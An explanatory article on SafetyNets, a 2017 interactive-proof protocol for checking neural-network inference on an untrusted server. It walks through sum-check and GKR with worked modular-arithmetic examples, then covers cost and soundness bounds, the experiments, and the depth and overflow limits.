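# SafetyNets: interactive proofs for verifying neural network inference on an untrusted cloud

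## How a client can check a computation without redoing it: the tools available before 2017

SafetyNets is a protocol that lets a client check whether a cloud server ran an agreed neural network correctly, with less work than running the network would take. It belongs to verifiable computing, the study of how a weak machine can check the work of a stronger one that it has no reason to trust. Most of the mathematics in SafetyNets comes from work that complexity theorists published between 1992 and 2013.

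### The untrusted cloud

In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) consider a client who pays a cloud company to classify a batch of inputs, such as images of handwritten digits. Both sides know the trained network, but when the server returns its answers, the client cannot tell without a lot of computation whether they came from that network. A "lazy" provider can save money by running a smaller and less accurate model, perhaps with one layer instead of several. Malware could make the server misread one particular digit every time, or let certain people past a face-recognition lock. The client wants to detect all of these deviations, but checking the execution will not reveal mistakes that the agreed network itself makes.

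A client can gain some assurance without any proof, but each method rests on an assumption that the client can hardly verify. With trusted hardware, the client relies on a special chip to certify what the server runs, so it must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the device. Auditing the server's running time, an approach for which Ghodsi and colleagues cite *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* (Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin, 1999), requires exact knowledge of the server's hardware and fails if the operator has secretly overclocked the machine. Walfish and Blumberg's survey, *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, describes two more methods. Running the job on several machines and comparing results works only if the machines fail independently, which is doubtful when a cloud runs the same hardware and software everywhere. Rechecking a small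 sample of answers works only if wrong answers are fairly common, so an attacker who alters one login in a million will probably go undetected.

A proof removes the need for these assumptions. The server returns its result with evidence that the result is correct, and the client checks the evidence. The check works the same way whether a wrong answer comes from malice, cost-cutting or a faulty disk.

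### Interactive proofs and the algebra they use

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between a prover (here the server) and a verifier (the client). The prover states a result and answers random challenges from the verifier, which then accepts or rejects the result. Completeness means that a prover who computed correctly and follows the protocol always convinces the verifier. Soundness means that the verifier almost never accepts a false result, whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has. The soundness error is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false result. Theorists often allow an error of 1/3, since repeating the protocol reduces it, but a working system needs a far smaller error.

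These protocols use arithmetic in a finite field F_p, the integers modulo a prime p. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 is 9 and 20 × 6 is 19. The protocols' security depends almost entirely on the fact, familiar from school algebra and also true in F_p, that a non-zero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points. If p is much larger than d, the two polynomials will almost certainly have different values at a point chosen at random from F_p.

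To use this fact, the two sides must write the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two elements of F_p. Matrix multiplication fits this form naturally, but finding the larger of two numbers does not.

The data must become polynomials as well, and the multilinear extension does that job. Take a two-by-two table and label its rows and columns 0 and 1:

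| | column 0 | column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| row 0 | 3 | 5 |
| row 1 | 2 | 7 |

Exactly one polynomial of degree at most one in each variable passes through all four entries. With t for the row and u for the column, it is

W(t,u) = 3(1−t)(1−u) + 5(1−t)u + 2t(1−u) + 7tu = 3 − t + 2u + 3tu.

At (1,0) this gives 2, which matches the table. W also has values where the table has no entry. At (4,6), for example, it is 3 − 4 + 12 + 72 = 83. These extra values are the reason for the construction. Suppose someone changes the 7 in the corner to an 8. A spot check of one random entry would miss the change three times out of four. But the extension gains a term tu, so the old and new versions agree only where t or u is zero. Modulo 101, that is 201 of the 10,201 possible points, or about 2 per cent. A single random evaluation therefore works as a fingerprint of the whole table. In general, by the Schwartz–Zippel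 lemma, the chance of a false match is at most the total degree divided by p. A larger table needs only more variables, one for each binary digit of the row and column numbers.

### The sum-check protocol

The central tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) devised in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* to settle questions about which problems have interactive proofs. Let g be a polynomial in n variables over F_p, with degree at most d in each. The prover claims that the values of g at all 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones add up to y. With 30 variables, checking this claim directly takes more than a billion evaluations of g, while the protocol needs 30 short messages from the prover and one evaluation by the verifier.

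In the first round, the prover leaves x₁ free, sums g over the 0/1 values of all the other variables, and sends the resulting one-variable polynomial h(x₁). The verifier checks that h has degree at most d and that h(0) + h(1) = y. It then picks a random q₁ from the whole field, sends it to the prover, and computes h(q₁). The new claim is that the remaining sum, with x₁ fixed at q₁, equals h(q₁). They repeat this process for each remaining variable. After n rounds, the only claim left to check is about the single value g(q₁, …, qₙ), which the verifier computes itself.

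A small case modulo 101 shows the mechanics. Let

g(x₁,x₂) = 2x₁² + x₁x₂ + 3x₂.

Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the true sum is 11.

- The prover claims 11 and sends h(x₁) = g(x₁,0) + g(x₁,1) = 4x₁² + x₁ + 3. The verifier computes h(0) + h(1) = 3 + 8 = 11 and goes on.
- The verifier sends the challenge 5. Since h(5) = 108, which is 7 modulo 101, the new claim is that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 7.
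- The prover sends g(5,x₂) = 50 + 8x₂. The verifier adds the values at 0 and 1, 50 + 58 = 108, and again gets 7.
- The verifier picks 10. The prover's line gives 50 + 80 = 130, or 29. The verifier computes g(5,10) = 50 + 50 + 30 = 130 from the original formula, also gets 29, and accepts.

If the prover claims 12, it can't send the true h, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so it has to send a different polynomial of degree at most two. Two different polynomials of degree at most two agree in at most two points, so the false one matches h at the verifier's random challenge with probability at most 2/101. A prover can reach that limit by sending 42x₁² + 13x₁ + 29, which agrees with h at 2 and 3. Its values at 0 and 1 are 29 and 84, which add up to 113, or 12 modulo 101. If the challenge is 2 or 3, the next claim is true, and the prover can pass the remaining checks by answering honestly.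 If the challenge is 5, the false polynomial gives 33 where the true value is 7, and the prover has to defend a new false claim.

A cheating prover has one more chance to escape detection in the next round. There g has degree one, and two different lines meet at most once, so the round adds at most 1/101 to the soundness error, for a total of 3/101. Ghodsi and colleagues give the general bound as nd/p, where n is the number of variables, d is the degree and p is the prime. Here that is 4/101, which is slightly looser because it counts degree two for both variables. An error of 3 or 4 per cent is too high in practice, but a larger prime reduces it. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, a sum over 40 variables of degree two has a soundness error of at most 80/p, about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

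The guarantee holds only if the verifier chooses each challenge at random and keeps it secret until the prover's message has arrived. A prover who knew beforehand that the challenge would be 5 could build a false polynomial that agrees with h at 5.

### From the output back to the input

Most computations worth outsourcing, including neural networks, are not sums over zeros and ones. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, reduces the task of checking them to checking such sums. *Delegating Computation* (2017), which describes the protocol, is the full version of a paper they first presented in 2008. Earlier interactive proofs turned an entire computation into one algebraic expression, and even an honest prover then needed more than polynomial time. GKR works on a circuit whose gates are arranged in layers, where each layer takes its inputs only from the one before it.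 It checks one layer at a time, starting from the output.

Number the output layer 1 and count upwards towards the input. Write Vᵢ for the multilinear extension of the gate values in layer i. The prover sends the claimed outputs. The verifier picks a random point z and evaluates the extension of those outputs there, which turns a long list of claims into one claim about V₁(z). The verifier cannot check this directly, because it has not run the circuit. But every gate value is a sum or product of two values one layer closer to the input, so Vᵢ(z) equals

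Σ β(z,p) · [ add(p,a,b) · (Vᵢ₊₁(a) + Vᵢ₊₁(b)) + mult(p,a,b) · Vᵢ₊₁(a) · Vᵢ₊₁(b) ].

The sum runs over the binary labels p of gates in layer i and the binary labels a and b of gates in layer i+1. On binary labels, add(p,a,b) is 1 if gate p adds the outputs of gates a and b, and 0 otherwise; mult does the same for multiplication. The factor β(z,p) is the weight that the multilinear extension gives to entry p at the point z.

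Sum-check can handle an expression of this form. After the final round, the verifier holds random points a* and b* and needs the values of Vᵢ₊₁ at both, which the prover supplies. Checking the two values separately would double the number of claims at every layer, so the protocol merges them. The prover sends the polynomial for Vᵢ₊₁ restricted to the line through a* and b*. The verifier checks it against the two values and picks a random point on the line, which leaves one claim about layer i+1. The process repeats, without the client seeing the values in between, until it reaches the input layer. The claim there concerns the client's own data, so the client evaluates that extension itself.

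Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the verifier's time grows nearly in proportion to the length of the input, multiplied by a factor polynomial in the circuit's depth and in the logarithm of its size. Wide, shallow circuits therefore gain the most. Ghodsi and colleagues chose a protocol of this family because its layers correspond almost perfectly to those of a neural network. The verifier also has to evaluate add and mult at random points. A short formula does this if the wiring is regular, but otherwise the verifier may have to go through the whole circuit beforehand, which is as much work as running it.

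### What the proof cost the prover

The prover's time in GKR is polynomial in the circuit's size S, but the constant or exponent could still be too large for practical use. The sum above ranges over triples of gates, so a direct implementation can take on the order of S³ steps, or 10¹⁸ for a circuit of a million gates. In *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011) cut this to S log S by using the fact that nearly all the terms are zero, because each gate has only one pair of inputs. They still judged their general-purpose implementation not yet practical for everyday use.

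Other research groups built proof systems on cryptography, which handled a wider range of programs but with more overhead. Walfish and Blumberg re-implemented the main systems and ran them on identical hardware. Provers generally took several orders of magnitude longer than the plain computation, and the two concluded in their survey that "these systems are basically toys." Part of the slowdown came from translating programs into circuits. TinyRAM accepted ordinary C programs by unrolling every step of a simulated processor into a circuit, and could handle only very short runs.

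*Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) described the prover that did the least work in that comparison, 10 to 100 times as much as the plain computation, depending on the baseline. It was fast because it was restricted to circuits in which a gate's label determines the labels of its inputs by a simple rule. Many circuits have this structure; in a binary tree, for example, gate p reads from gates 2p and 2p+1. The sum then needs to range over p alone, and the prover can reuse its work from round to round. It keeps a table of values and folds it to half its length after each challenge, so the total work is S + S/2 + S/4 and so on, which is less than 2S and has no logarithmic factor.

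For the product of two 512 × 512 matrices, Thaler measured 9,759 seconds of prover time with the earlier method and 37.85 seconds with the new one. Evaluating the circuit without a proof took 6.07 seconds. The verifier took a tenth of a second, and with p = 2⁶¹ − 1 its chance of accepting a false result was below 2⁻⁴⁵. The method helps much less with computations that are hard to express as additions and multiplications. An ordinary program can count the non-zero entries of a vector of about a million numbers in under 0.01 seconds, but the prover took 17.28 seconds because the circuit has to raise every entry to the power p − 1 to turn it into a 0 or a 1.

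Thaler also gave a separate protocol for matrix products that does without a circuit. If D = AB, and the same letters stand for the multilinear extensions, then for any points r₁ and r₂

D(r₁,r₂) = Σ A(r₁,j) · B(j,r₂),

where j runs over the binary labels of the columns of A. For matrices with 2,048 rows and columns this is a sum-check over just eleven variables. The prover may compute D with whatever algorithm it likes and adds only about n² steps for the proof. At that size the multiplication took 73.65 seconds in the field, the proof another 0.13 seconds, and the verifier's check 2.89 seconds. The 0.13 seconds flatters the method somewhat, since the same multiplication on ordinary 64-bit integers took 18.23 seconds; most of the price lies in working modulo p at all. Size matters too. On 128 × 128 matrices Walfish and Blumberg found that Thaler's verifier needed 12 milliseconds, while simply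 multiplying the matrices in floating point took 3.5. The client starts to save only on larger matrices, because its work grows roughly with n² and the standard multiplication with n³.

Freivalds' method, a fast way to check matrix products, had existed for decades. To check a claim that D = AB, the verifier picks a random vector x and compares Dx with A(Bx). The prover does no extra work. But when one product feeds into another, as in a neural network, the verifier needs every intermediate matrix in full, so the server has to send them all. Thaler's protocol instead ends with a claim about one value of A's extension and one value of B's. If B is the result of an earlier step, the next check can start from that single value of B's extension, so the server never has to send B.

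## The 2017 protocol, layer by layer

A neural network alternates matrix products with simple operations on individual numbers. Thaler's protocol can check a chain of matrix products, but not the operations in between. Ghodsi and colleagues added a check for one such operation, squaring, and combined the two checks so that one run verifies the whole network.

### Which networks qualify

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of trained weights, adds a constant called a bias to each result, and applies an activation function. SafetyNets can verify a network's inference if every step up to the last activation uses only additions and multiplications in F_p. The layers can be fully connected, so that every output depends on every input, or convolutional, where a small grid of weights slides across an image. A convolution is also multiplication by a matrix, most of whose entries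 are zero. The activation function must be a polynomial with coefficients in F_p. Ghodsi and colleagues use the quadratic activation, which squares each value, and cite earlier work that found such networks as expressive as networks of on-off threshold units.

Most networks use a different activation, ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Every function on F_p equals some polynomial, but the polynomial for ReLU has degree at least (p+1)/2. This is because the protocol uses the upper half of the field to represent negative numbers, so ReLU agrees with the polynomial x at the (p+1)/2 points from 0 to (p−1)/2 and differs from it everywhere else. Two different polynomials can agree at that many points only if one of them has degree at least (p+1)/2, and x has degree 1. For p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the degree is more than 10¹⁸, so one sum-check message could need that many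 coefficients, and the bound on the soundness error would be above one half.

Max pooling fails for the same reason. A pooling layer shrinks an image by replacing each small block of values with a single number. Max pooling keeps the largest value, and the larger of a and b is b + ReLU(a − b). SafetyNets uses sum pooling instead, which adds up the values in the block. This sum is also a matrix product, so SafetyNets can merge the pooling and the next layer's weights into one matrix. Sigmoid and softmax activations need exponentials and division, so SafetyNets can't use them inside the network. The last layer usually applies softmax to turn scores into probabilities, but the client can do that itself with little computation.

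The network's numbers must all be integers between −(p−1)/2 and (p−1)/2. The network can be trained with ordinary decimals and converted to integers afterwards. But a value that grows past the limit wraps around modulo p, and the proof certifies the wrapped value. Repeated squaring makes this a real risk, which is one reason to choose a large prime. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues later addressed the integer restriction in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*. Their version of sum-check lets the verifier accept small discrepancies, as floating-point arithmetic requires, and its soundness weakens gradually as the tolerance grows relative to the error in the prover's claim.

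### From the scores back to the inputs

The client and the server both know the weights, and the server sees the inputs, so the protocol keeps nothing private. The client sends a batch of b inputs as the columns of a matrix x. The matrix yᵢ holds the values that enter layer i+1, starting with y₀ = x, and wᵢ holds that layer's weights. If we leave biases aside for now, the layer computes zᵢ = wᵢyᵢ and then squares every entry of zᵢ to get yᵢ₊₁. W, Y and Z stand for the multilinear extensions of these matrices.

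In a network of L layers, the server runs the computation and sends the scores z_{L−1}, the values just before the final softmax, instead of the finished probabilities. Both are the same size, so this uses no extra bandwidth. The client then picks a random point (q,r), where q has one coordinate for each binary digit of a neuron's index and r has one for each binary digit of an input's index. It evaluates the extension of the scores at that point, so it has one number to check instead of a whole matrix.

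That number depends on the last layer's weights and on the activations that entered it:

Zᵢ(q,r) = Σ Wᵢ(q,j) · Yᵢ(j,r),

where j runs over the binary labels of the nᵢ neurons that feed the layer. This is Thaler's formula for matrix products in new letters. A sum-check over j ends at a random point s, where the client needs Wᵢ(q,s) and Yᵢ(s,r). It computes the first from its own copy of the weights. For the second it has only the server's word, because it has never seen the activations inside the network.

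The activations are squares of the values one step earlier, so it is tempting to ask for Zᵢ₋₁(s,r) and square it. That fails, because the square of a multilinear extension has degree two in each variable, while Yᵢ has degree one. The two polynomials agree wherever all the coordinates are 0 or 1, but generally not at a random point. Ghodsi and colleagues therefore use a second sum:

Yᵢ(s,r) = Σ I(s,j) · I(r,k) · Zᵢ₋₁(j,k)²,

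where j runs over the labels of the neurons and k over those of the inputs in the batch. I is the multilinear extension of the identity matrix, the same weighting function that appeared as β in GKR. The formula squares only at the binary points, where squaring is correct, and uses the weights to extend the results to (s,r). It follows from a lemma of Thaler's: both sides have degree one in each coordinate of s and r and agree at all binary points, and only one polynomial can do that.

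The sum-check on this formula ends with a claim about Zᵢ₋₁ at a single new random point, and the next matrix check starts from that claim. General GKR has to merge two claims at every layer because each gate reads from two others. A squaring gate reads the same value twice, so no merging is needed. The client also doesn't have to evaluate a description of the circuit's wiring, only I, which has a short formula with one factor per binary digit.

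The two checks alternate down to the first layer, where the last claim is about a value of the extension of x. The client computes that value itself and accepts if it matches the claim. If any check fails, the client rejects the whole batch, even if only one input's score was wrong.

To handle biases, Ghodsi and colleagues write Zᵢ(q,r) as a weighted sum of the bias-free product and the bias, and run another sum-check on it. The client could instead compute the bias term itself and subtract it, with no further messages. This works because the multilinear extension of a sum of tables is the sum of their extensions, and every column receives the same biases. Zᵢ(q,r) is therefore the extension of wᵢyᵢ at (q,r) plus the extension of the bias vector at q.

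### One layer modulo 101

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons on each side and the batch has two inputs. The values before squaring are [[1,2],[3,4]], with one row per neuron and one column per input. Squaring each value gives the activations [[1,4],[9,16]]. The weight matrix is also [[1,2],[3,4]], and multiplying it by the activations gives [[19,36],[39,76]].

The server sends this output. The extension of the output table is

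Z(t,u) = 19 + 20t + 17u + 20tu.

The client picks the point (2,3) and gets 19 + 40 + 51 + 120 = 230, which is 28 modulo 101. For the matrix check, the server needs W(2,j) = 5 + j and Y(j,3) = 10 + 20j. It multiplies them and sends

(5 + j)(10 + 20j) = 50 + 9j + 20j²,

with the coefficients reduced modulo 101. At 0 and 1 this gives 50 and 79, which add up to 129, or 28, as they should. The client sends the challenge 7, where the polynomial's value is 83. From its own weights it computes W(2,7) = 12. The server states that Y(7,3) is 150, or 49, and the client confirms that 12 × 49 = 588 is 83 modulo 101.

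The next step is to check the 49. The values before squaring have the extension 1 + 2t + u, which equals 18 at (7,3). Its square is 324, or 21 modulo 101, not 49, so an honest server would fail a check that simply squared the extension.

The weighted sum also gives 49. The weights I(7,0) and I(7,1) are −6 and 7, while I(3,0) and I(3,1) are −2 and 3. The four terms are therefore 12 × 1, −18 × 4, −14 × 9 and 21 × 16, and their sum is 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The client doesn't have the four values, so it cannot add these terms itself. Instead, the two sides run a sum-check with one round for j and one for k.

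- The server sends (13j − 6)(4j² + 16j + 10), multiplied out. Its values at 0 and 1 are −60 and 210, which add up to 150. The client sends the challenge 4, and the polynomial's value there is 6,348, or 86.
- The server sends 46(5k − 2)(9 + k)², also multiplied out. Its values at 0 and 1 are −7,452 and 13,800, which add up to 6,348. The client sends the challenge 5, where the value is 15.
- The server states that the extension of the values before squaring is 14 at (4,5). The client computes I(7,4) = 46 and I(3,5) = 23 and confirms that 46 × 23 × 14² is 15 modulo 101.

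The claim that Z is 14 at (4,5) passes to the layer below. The server could also have stated 87, which is −14 and has the same square. The client would not notice at this step, but the server would then have to defend a false claim in the next one.

Suppose the server changes the 76 in its output to 77. The client's value at (2,3) rises by 6, to 34. If the server then sends the honest polynomial, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 28, and the client rejects. To pass this check, the server has to send a false polynomial, such as 53 + 9j + 20j², whose values do add up to 34. At the challenge 7, this polynomial gives 86 instead of 83. The client knows that W(2,7) is 12, so the server has to claim that Y(7,3) is 24, since 12 × 24 is 86 modulo 101. The true value is 49. The false claim about the output has led to a false claim about Y, so the honest message for the squaring check will again have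 the wrong sum.

A server that makes a false claim about the output will still have a false claim at the first layer, unless it gets lucky on one of the challenges. The client then compares that claim with the real inputs. The client cannot skip its own evaluations. In a small example from MIT's cryptography lecture notes, *SumCheck* (2026), a cheating prover passes every round and fails only when the verifier evaluates the original polynomial.

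### The cost of each step

The table gives the work for each kind of check, up to constant factors, and the number of field elements the two sides exchange. Logarithms are base 2.

| Check | Server's extra work | Client's work | Elements exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product wᵢyᵢ | nᵢ(nᵢ₊₁ + b) | nᵢnᵢ₊₁ | 4 log nᵢ |
| Squaring, to obtain yᵢ | b·nᵢ | log(b·nᵢ) | 5 log(b·nᵢ) |

Ghodsi and colleagues print nᵢ₋₁ in the first row where the table has nᵢ₊₁. The printed index is a slip, because they define wᵢ as having nᵢ₊₁ rows and nᵢ columns. The fours and fives come from the degrees of the polynomials sent as messages. In the matrix check, each message is a quadratic with three coefficients, and the client's challenge brings the total to four elements. In the squaring check, I contributes degree one and Z² degree two, so each message is a cubic with four coefficients, and the challenge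 brings the total to five.

The client's computing time for a matrix check comes from evaluating the extension of the weights, which takes time proportional to the number of weights. For matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, the lecture slides *Lecture 5* list 0.30 seconds for a linear-time verifier in Thaler's protocol, compared with 2.89 seconds for the version he timed in 2013.

The speech recognition network that Ghodsi and colleagues built has 1,845 inputs, three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and 183 outputs, for a total of about 12.1 million weights. Running it on a batch of 2,048 inputs takes almost 25 billion multiplications. To check the result, the client goes through the weights, inputs and scores once, about 16 million numbers in all, and does a few operations on each. About three quarters of these numbers are weights, and going through them takes the same work for any batch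 size. With a single input the client would save nothing, because running the network also takes about one multiplication per weight. SafetyNets therefore saves work only for clients who have many inputs to classify at once.

The server's extra work is also small. Between two of the hidden layers, the multiplication takes about 8 billion steps, while the matrix check takes on the order of 8 million.

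Each number from 0 to 1,999 needs 11 binary digits, and so do the labels of the inputs and of the batch. The four matrix checks therefore exchange 4 × 44 = 176 elements and the three squaring checks 5 × 66 = 330. At eight bytes each, these 506 elements take about 4 kilobytes, while the scores take about 3 megabytes. If the client checked each layer separately with Thaler's protocol, the server would also have to send the values of all three hidden layers, about 12.3 million numbers or 98 megabytes. Avoiding that traffic is the main practical gain from joining the checks.

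### How likely a false result is to pass

Ghodsi and colleagues prove that the client accepts a wrong result with probability less than

3b(n₀ + n₁ + … + n_L)/p.

The speech network's widths add up to 8,028. With b = 2,048 and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the error bound is 49,324,032/p, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (2^−35.4). This is consistent with the paper's statement that the error stays below 2⁻³⁰ in practice.

The true error is far smaller than that, because the SafetyNets proof uses the number of table entries where it could use the number of variables. For squaring in a layer of 2,000 neurons, this adds 3 × 2,048 × 2,000 = 12,288,000 to the numerator. The sum-check there has only 22 variables, each of degree three, so the standard bound, the number of variables times the degree, is 66. Thaler's own analysis also uses the logarithm, adding 2 log n to the numerator for checking an n × n output at one random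 point.

The same count for the whole network, without biases, has three parts:

- Checking the scores at one random point adds 8 + 11 = 19.
- The four matrix checks have 11 variables each, of degree two, and add 88.
- The three squaring checks have 22 variables each, of degree three, and add 198.

The total is 305/p, or about 2^−52.7, roughly 160,000 times smaller than the printed bound. The sum-checks for biases would raise the numerator to 387, and the subtraction shortcut would add nothing. If every width and the batch size doubled, the printed bound would grow fourfold, while the tighter one would rise from 305/p to 333/p. A much bigger network would need a larger prime to hold its values long before it needed one for soundness.

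This probability depends only on the client's random choices. The bound is the same whether one score in a batch is altered or all of them are invented. Because the bound comes from counting the points at which polynomials can agree, SafetyNets does not rely on any cipher or hash function being hard to break. In exchange, the client has to take part throughout the protocol, which takes 110 sum-check rounds for the speech network.

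## The 2017 experiments and the limits they exposed

Ghodsi and colleagues tested SafetyNets on three classification tasks and measured running times on a laptop processor, an Intel Core i7-4600U at 2.1 GHz. Their networks had three or four layers of weights, while the best image classifiers already had dozens.

### Accuracy on digits and speech

The first task was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The second, MNIST-Back-Rand, puts a random background behind the digits and has only 10,000 training images. The third used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, and required the network to identify the speech sound in a short slice of audio. Each input combines that slice with the seven before and the seven after it. The 24 speakers in the test set are separate from the 462 in the training set.

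For the digits, Ghodsi and colleagues used two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters, each followed by squaring and sum pooling, and then one fully connected layer. The fully connected speech network follows a design that Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, had used for the same task. Ghodsi and colleagues also trained a twin of each network with ReLU in place of squaring. The squaring networks did about as well as their twins and learned somewhat faster, although the team had to cap the size of the training steps, because squaring can make them very large. After conversion to integers, the squaring networks had these test errors:

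| Task | Layers of weights | Prime | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 2⁶¹ − 1 | 0.63% |
| MNIST-Back-Rand | 3 | 2⁶¹ − 1 | 4.67% |
| TIMIT | 4 | 2¹²⁷ − 1 | 25.7% |

(In their June 2017 preprint, Ghodsi and colleagues gave the larger prime for MNIST as well.)

In their abstract, Ghodsi and colleagues claim "state-of-the-art" accuracies of 99.4 per cent on MNIST and 75.22 per cent on TIMIT. The MNIST figure fits their table, but the table's TIMIT error of 25.7 per cent means an accuracy of 74.3 per cent. The higher figure may be the accuracy before rounding to integers; they do not explain it. Neither score was state of the art, since they also cite an MNIST error of 0.45 per cent, from a network with an activation that SafetyNets cannot handle, and a TIMIT error of 18.5 per cent, from Ba and Caruana's ensemble of nine networks. Ba and Caruana also trained a single ReLU network of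 the same shape as the SafetyNets one and got 21.9 per cent. However, they measured phone error rate, which also counts missing and extra sounds in a transcript, and the SafetyNets figure may be a different measure. The comparison with the matching ReLU networks is better evidence, but it supports only the narrower claim that squaring reduces accuracy little, if at all, in networks this small.

### What the timings were measured against

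With batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs, the client checked the speech network's results 8 to 82 times faster than it could have run the network. Generating the proof added about 5 per cent to the server's running time. At a batch size of 2,048, the client and server exchanged less than 8 KB of protocol messages. This matches the count of 506 field elements for this network, which take 16 bytes each with the 127-bit prime, or 8,096 bytes in total.

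Both time comparisons use the network run as an arithmetic circuit modulo p as their baseline, and nobody who didn't need a proof would run it that way. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) put the speed of the SafetyNets speech network at about 13 inputs a second on a notebook processor. They ran the same model in an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and it handled more than 3,500 inputs a second. The hardware was different, but that can explain only a small part of the 270-fold gap. The 5 per cent is therefore only the time the proof adds once the server is using field arithmetic, which slows the network far more than the proof does.

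The client's saving shrinks in the same way. At 13 inputs a second, a batch of 2,048 takes about 158 seconds, so a client that is 82 times faster needs about 2 seconds for its checks. The enclave would process the batch in 0.6 seconds. On these figures, a client with a similar machine would have finished sooner by running the network itself in ordinary arithmetic. A better implementation might reverse that result. Ghodsi and colleagues used Thaler's 2013 code for the matrix checks, and a later linear-time verifier did the client's part of those checks almost ten times faster.

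Ghodsi and colleagues also made a rough comparison with CryptoNets. Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016), in *CryptoNets*, used homomorphic encryption to let a server classify encrypted inputs without seeing them. This keeps the data private but gives the client no assurance that the answers are right. The encryption supports only additions and multiplications, so CryptoNets has much the same restrictions as SafetyNets. For a batch of 4,096 digits and a similar network, the CryptoNets client needed about 600 seconds, mostly for encryption, and the SafetyNets client needed less than 10. In the preprint, Ghodsi and colleagues concluded that integrity looked more achievable in practice than privacy. They sensibly dropped that sentence from the final version, since the two systems ran on different machines and were built for different purposes. Private inference also soon got faster.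 *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference*, a later paper in the CryptoNets line, reports a more than tenfold cut in latency.

### Why depth is the main limit

Trained weights are decimals, often small ones such as 0.07. To turn them into integers, Ghodsi and colleagues multiply every weight by a constant β, multiply every input by a constant α, and round. The first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so its values come out αβ times too large. Squaring turns that factor into α²β², and the second layer's weights contribute another β. The factor roughly squares itself at every layer, so its length in bits roughly doubles:

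| Layer | Scaling factor | Bits when α = β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | αβ | 8 |
| 2 | α²β³ | 20 |
| 3 | α⁴β⁷ | 44 |
| 4 | α⁸β¹⁵ | 92 |
| 5 | α¹⁶β³¹ | 188 |

Ordinary integer inference avoids this growth by dividing after every layer and rounding the result. Tramèr and Boneh do this in their own system, where no value needs more than 24 bits. An arithmetic circuit can't divide and round this way. It can multiply by the inverse of 2, which is 51 modulo 101, but this halves only even numbers correctly. For example, 6 × 51 is 306, which reduces to 3, but 7 × 51 is 357, which reduces to 54 instead of something close to 3.5. A polynomial that rounds correctly would need an enormous degree, for much the same reason that one computing ReLU would.

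The paper's measurements confirm the growth, once a labelling error is corrected. Ghodsi and colleagues recorded the largest value in the MNIST-Back-Rand network for 25 combinations of α and β. The network has three layers of weights, so doubling β should multiply the maximum by about 2⁷, or 128, and doubling α by about 2⁴, or 16. The printed table shows the reverse. Doubling α from 8 to 16, with β at 4, raises the maximum from 4.0 × 10¹⁰ to 5.5 × 10¹², a factor of 138. Doubling β from 8 to 16, with α at 4, raises it only from 6.1 × 10⁹ to 9.4 × 10¹⁰, a factor of 15. Ghodsi and colleagues almost certainly swapped the two labels. The error rates also support this explanation. With the printed β at 16, the validation error falls from 18.8 to 3.6 per cent as the printed α rises from 4 to 16, while changes in the printed β hardly affect it. This would be expected if the printed α is really the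 weight scale, because coarse rounding turns small weights into zeros.

The swap does not affect the final choice, which was 16 for both. With that choice, the largest value was 1.3 × 10¹⁵, or about 50 bits, of which 44 came from the scaling and 6 from the data. The paper also misprints the largest value that the 61-bit prime allows as 1.35 × 10¹⁸. The correct value is (p − 1)/2, or 1.15 × 10¹⁸. Ghodsi and colleagues evidently applied the right limit, because they marked a combination that reached 1.3 × 10¹⁸ as too large. The printed formula for scaling the biases gives αβ², α²β³ and α⁴β⁵ for the first three layers. Only the second is correct, because a bias must have the same scale as the values it is added to.

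The speech network has one more layer. With both scales at 16, it needs at least 92 bits, which is too many for the 61-bit prime but fits the 127-bit one. A fifth layer would need 188 bits and fit neither. With scales of 8, the fifth layer would still need 141 bits. With scales of 4, it would need 94 and fit the longer prime, but a weight scale of 4 produced errors of almost 19 per cent on the noisy digits. Each doubling of the prime's length allows about one extra layer, but a longer prime slows down every multiplication. At layer 18, a modest depth for an image classifier, scales of 16 would require numbers of about 1.6 million bits.

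Deep squaring networks were also hard to train, even with ordinary decimals. In *Sisyphus*, Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021) replaced every ReLU in a range of networks with low-degree polynomials. The squaring networks matched the originals on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an 18-layer network could not be trained until they added a step to keep its values in range. It then reached 83.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.2 per cent for the ReLU version. The cause was again exponential growth from layer to layer, this time in the activations.

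Researchers have since made progress in training networks with polynomial activations. In *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Al Hossain and Rahman (2025) penalised activations that left a fixed range. Their 18-layer network with degree-2 activations reached 89 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91 per cent with ReLU. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. Their method would not solve the scaling problem in SafetyNets, because it keeps the activations small but leaves the powers of α and β in place. They designed it for encrypted inference and used CKKS, an encryption scheme with a rescaling operation that divides the scale back down after each multiplication.

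### Wrong answers with valid proofs

The protocol does not detect when a value exceeds the range the field can represent. Modulo 101, for example, that range is −50 to 50. If a neuron's value is 8, its square is 64, which represents −37. The next layer uses −37, and every check still passes because 64 is the correct square modulo 101. An honest server can therefore give the client a valid proof of a meaningless score.

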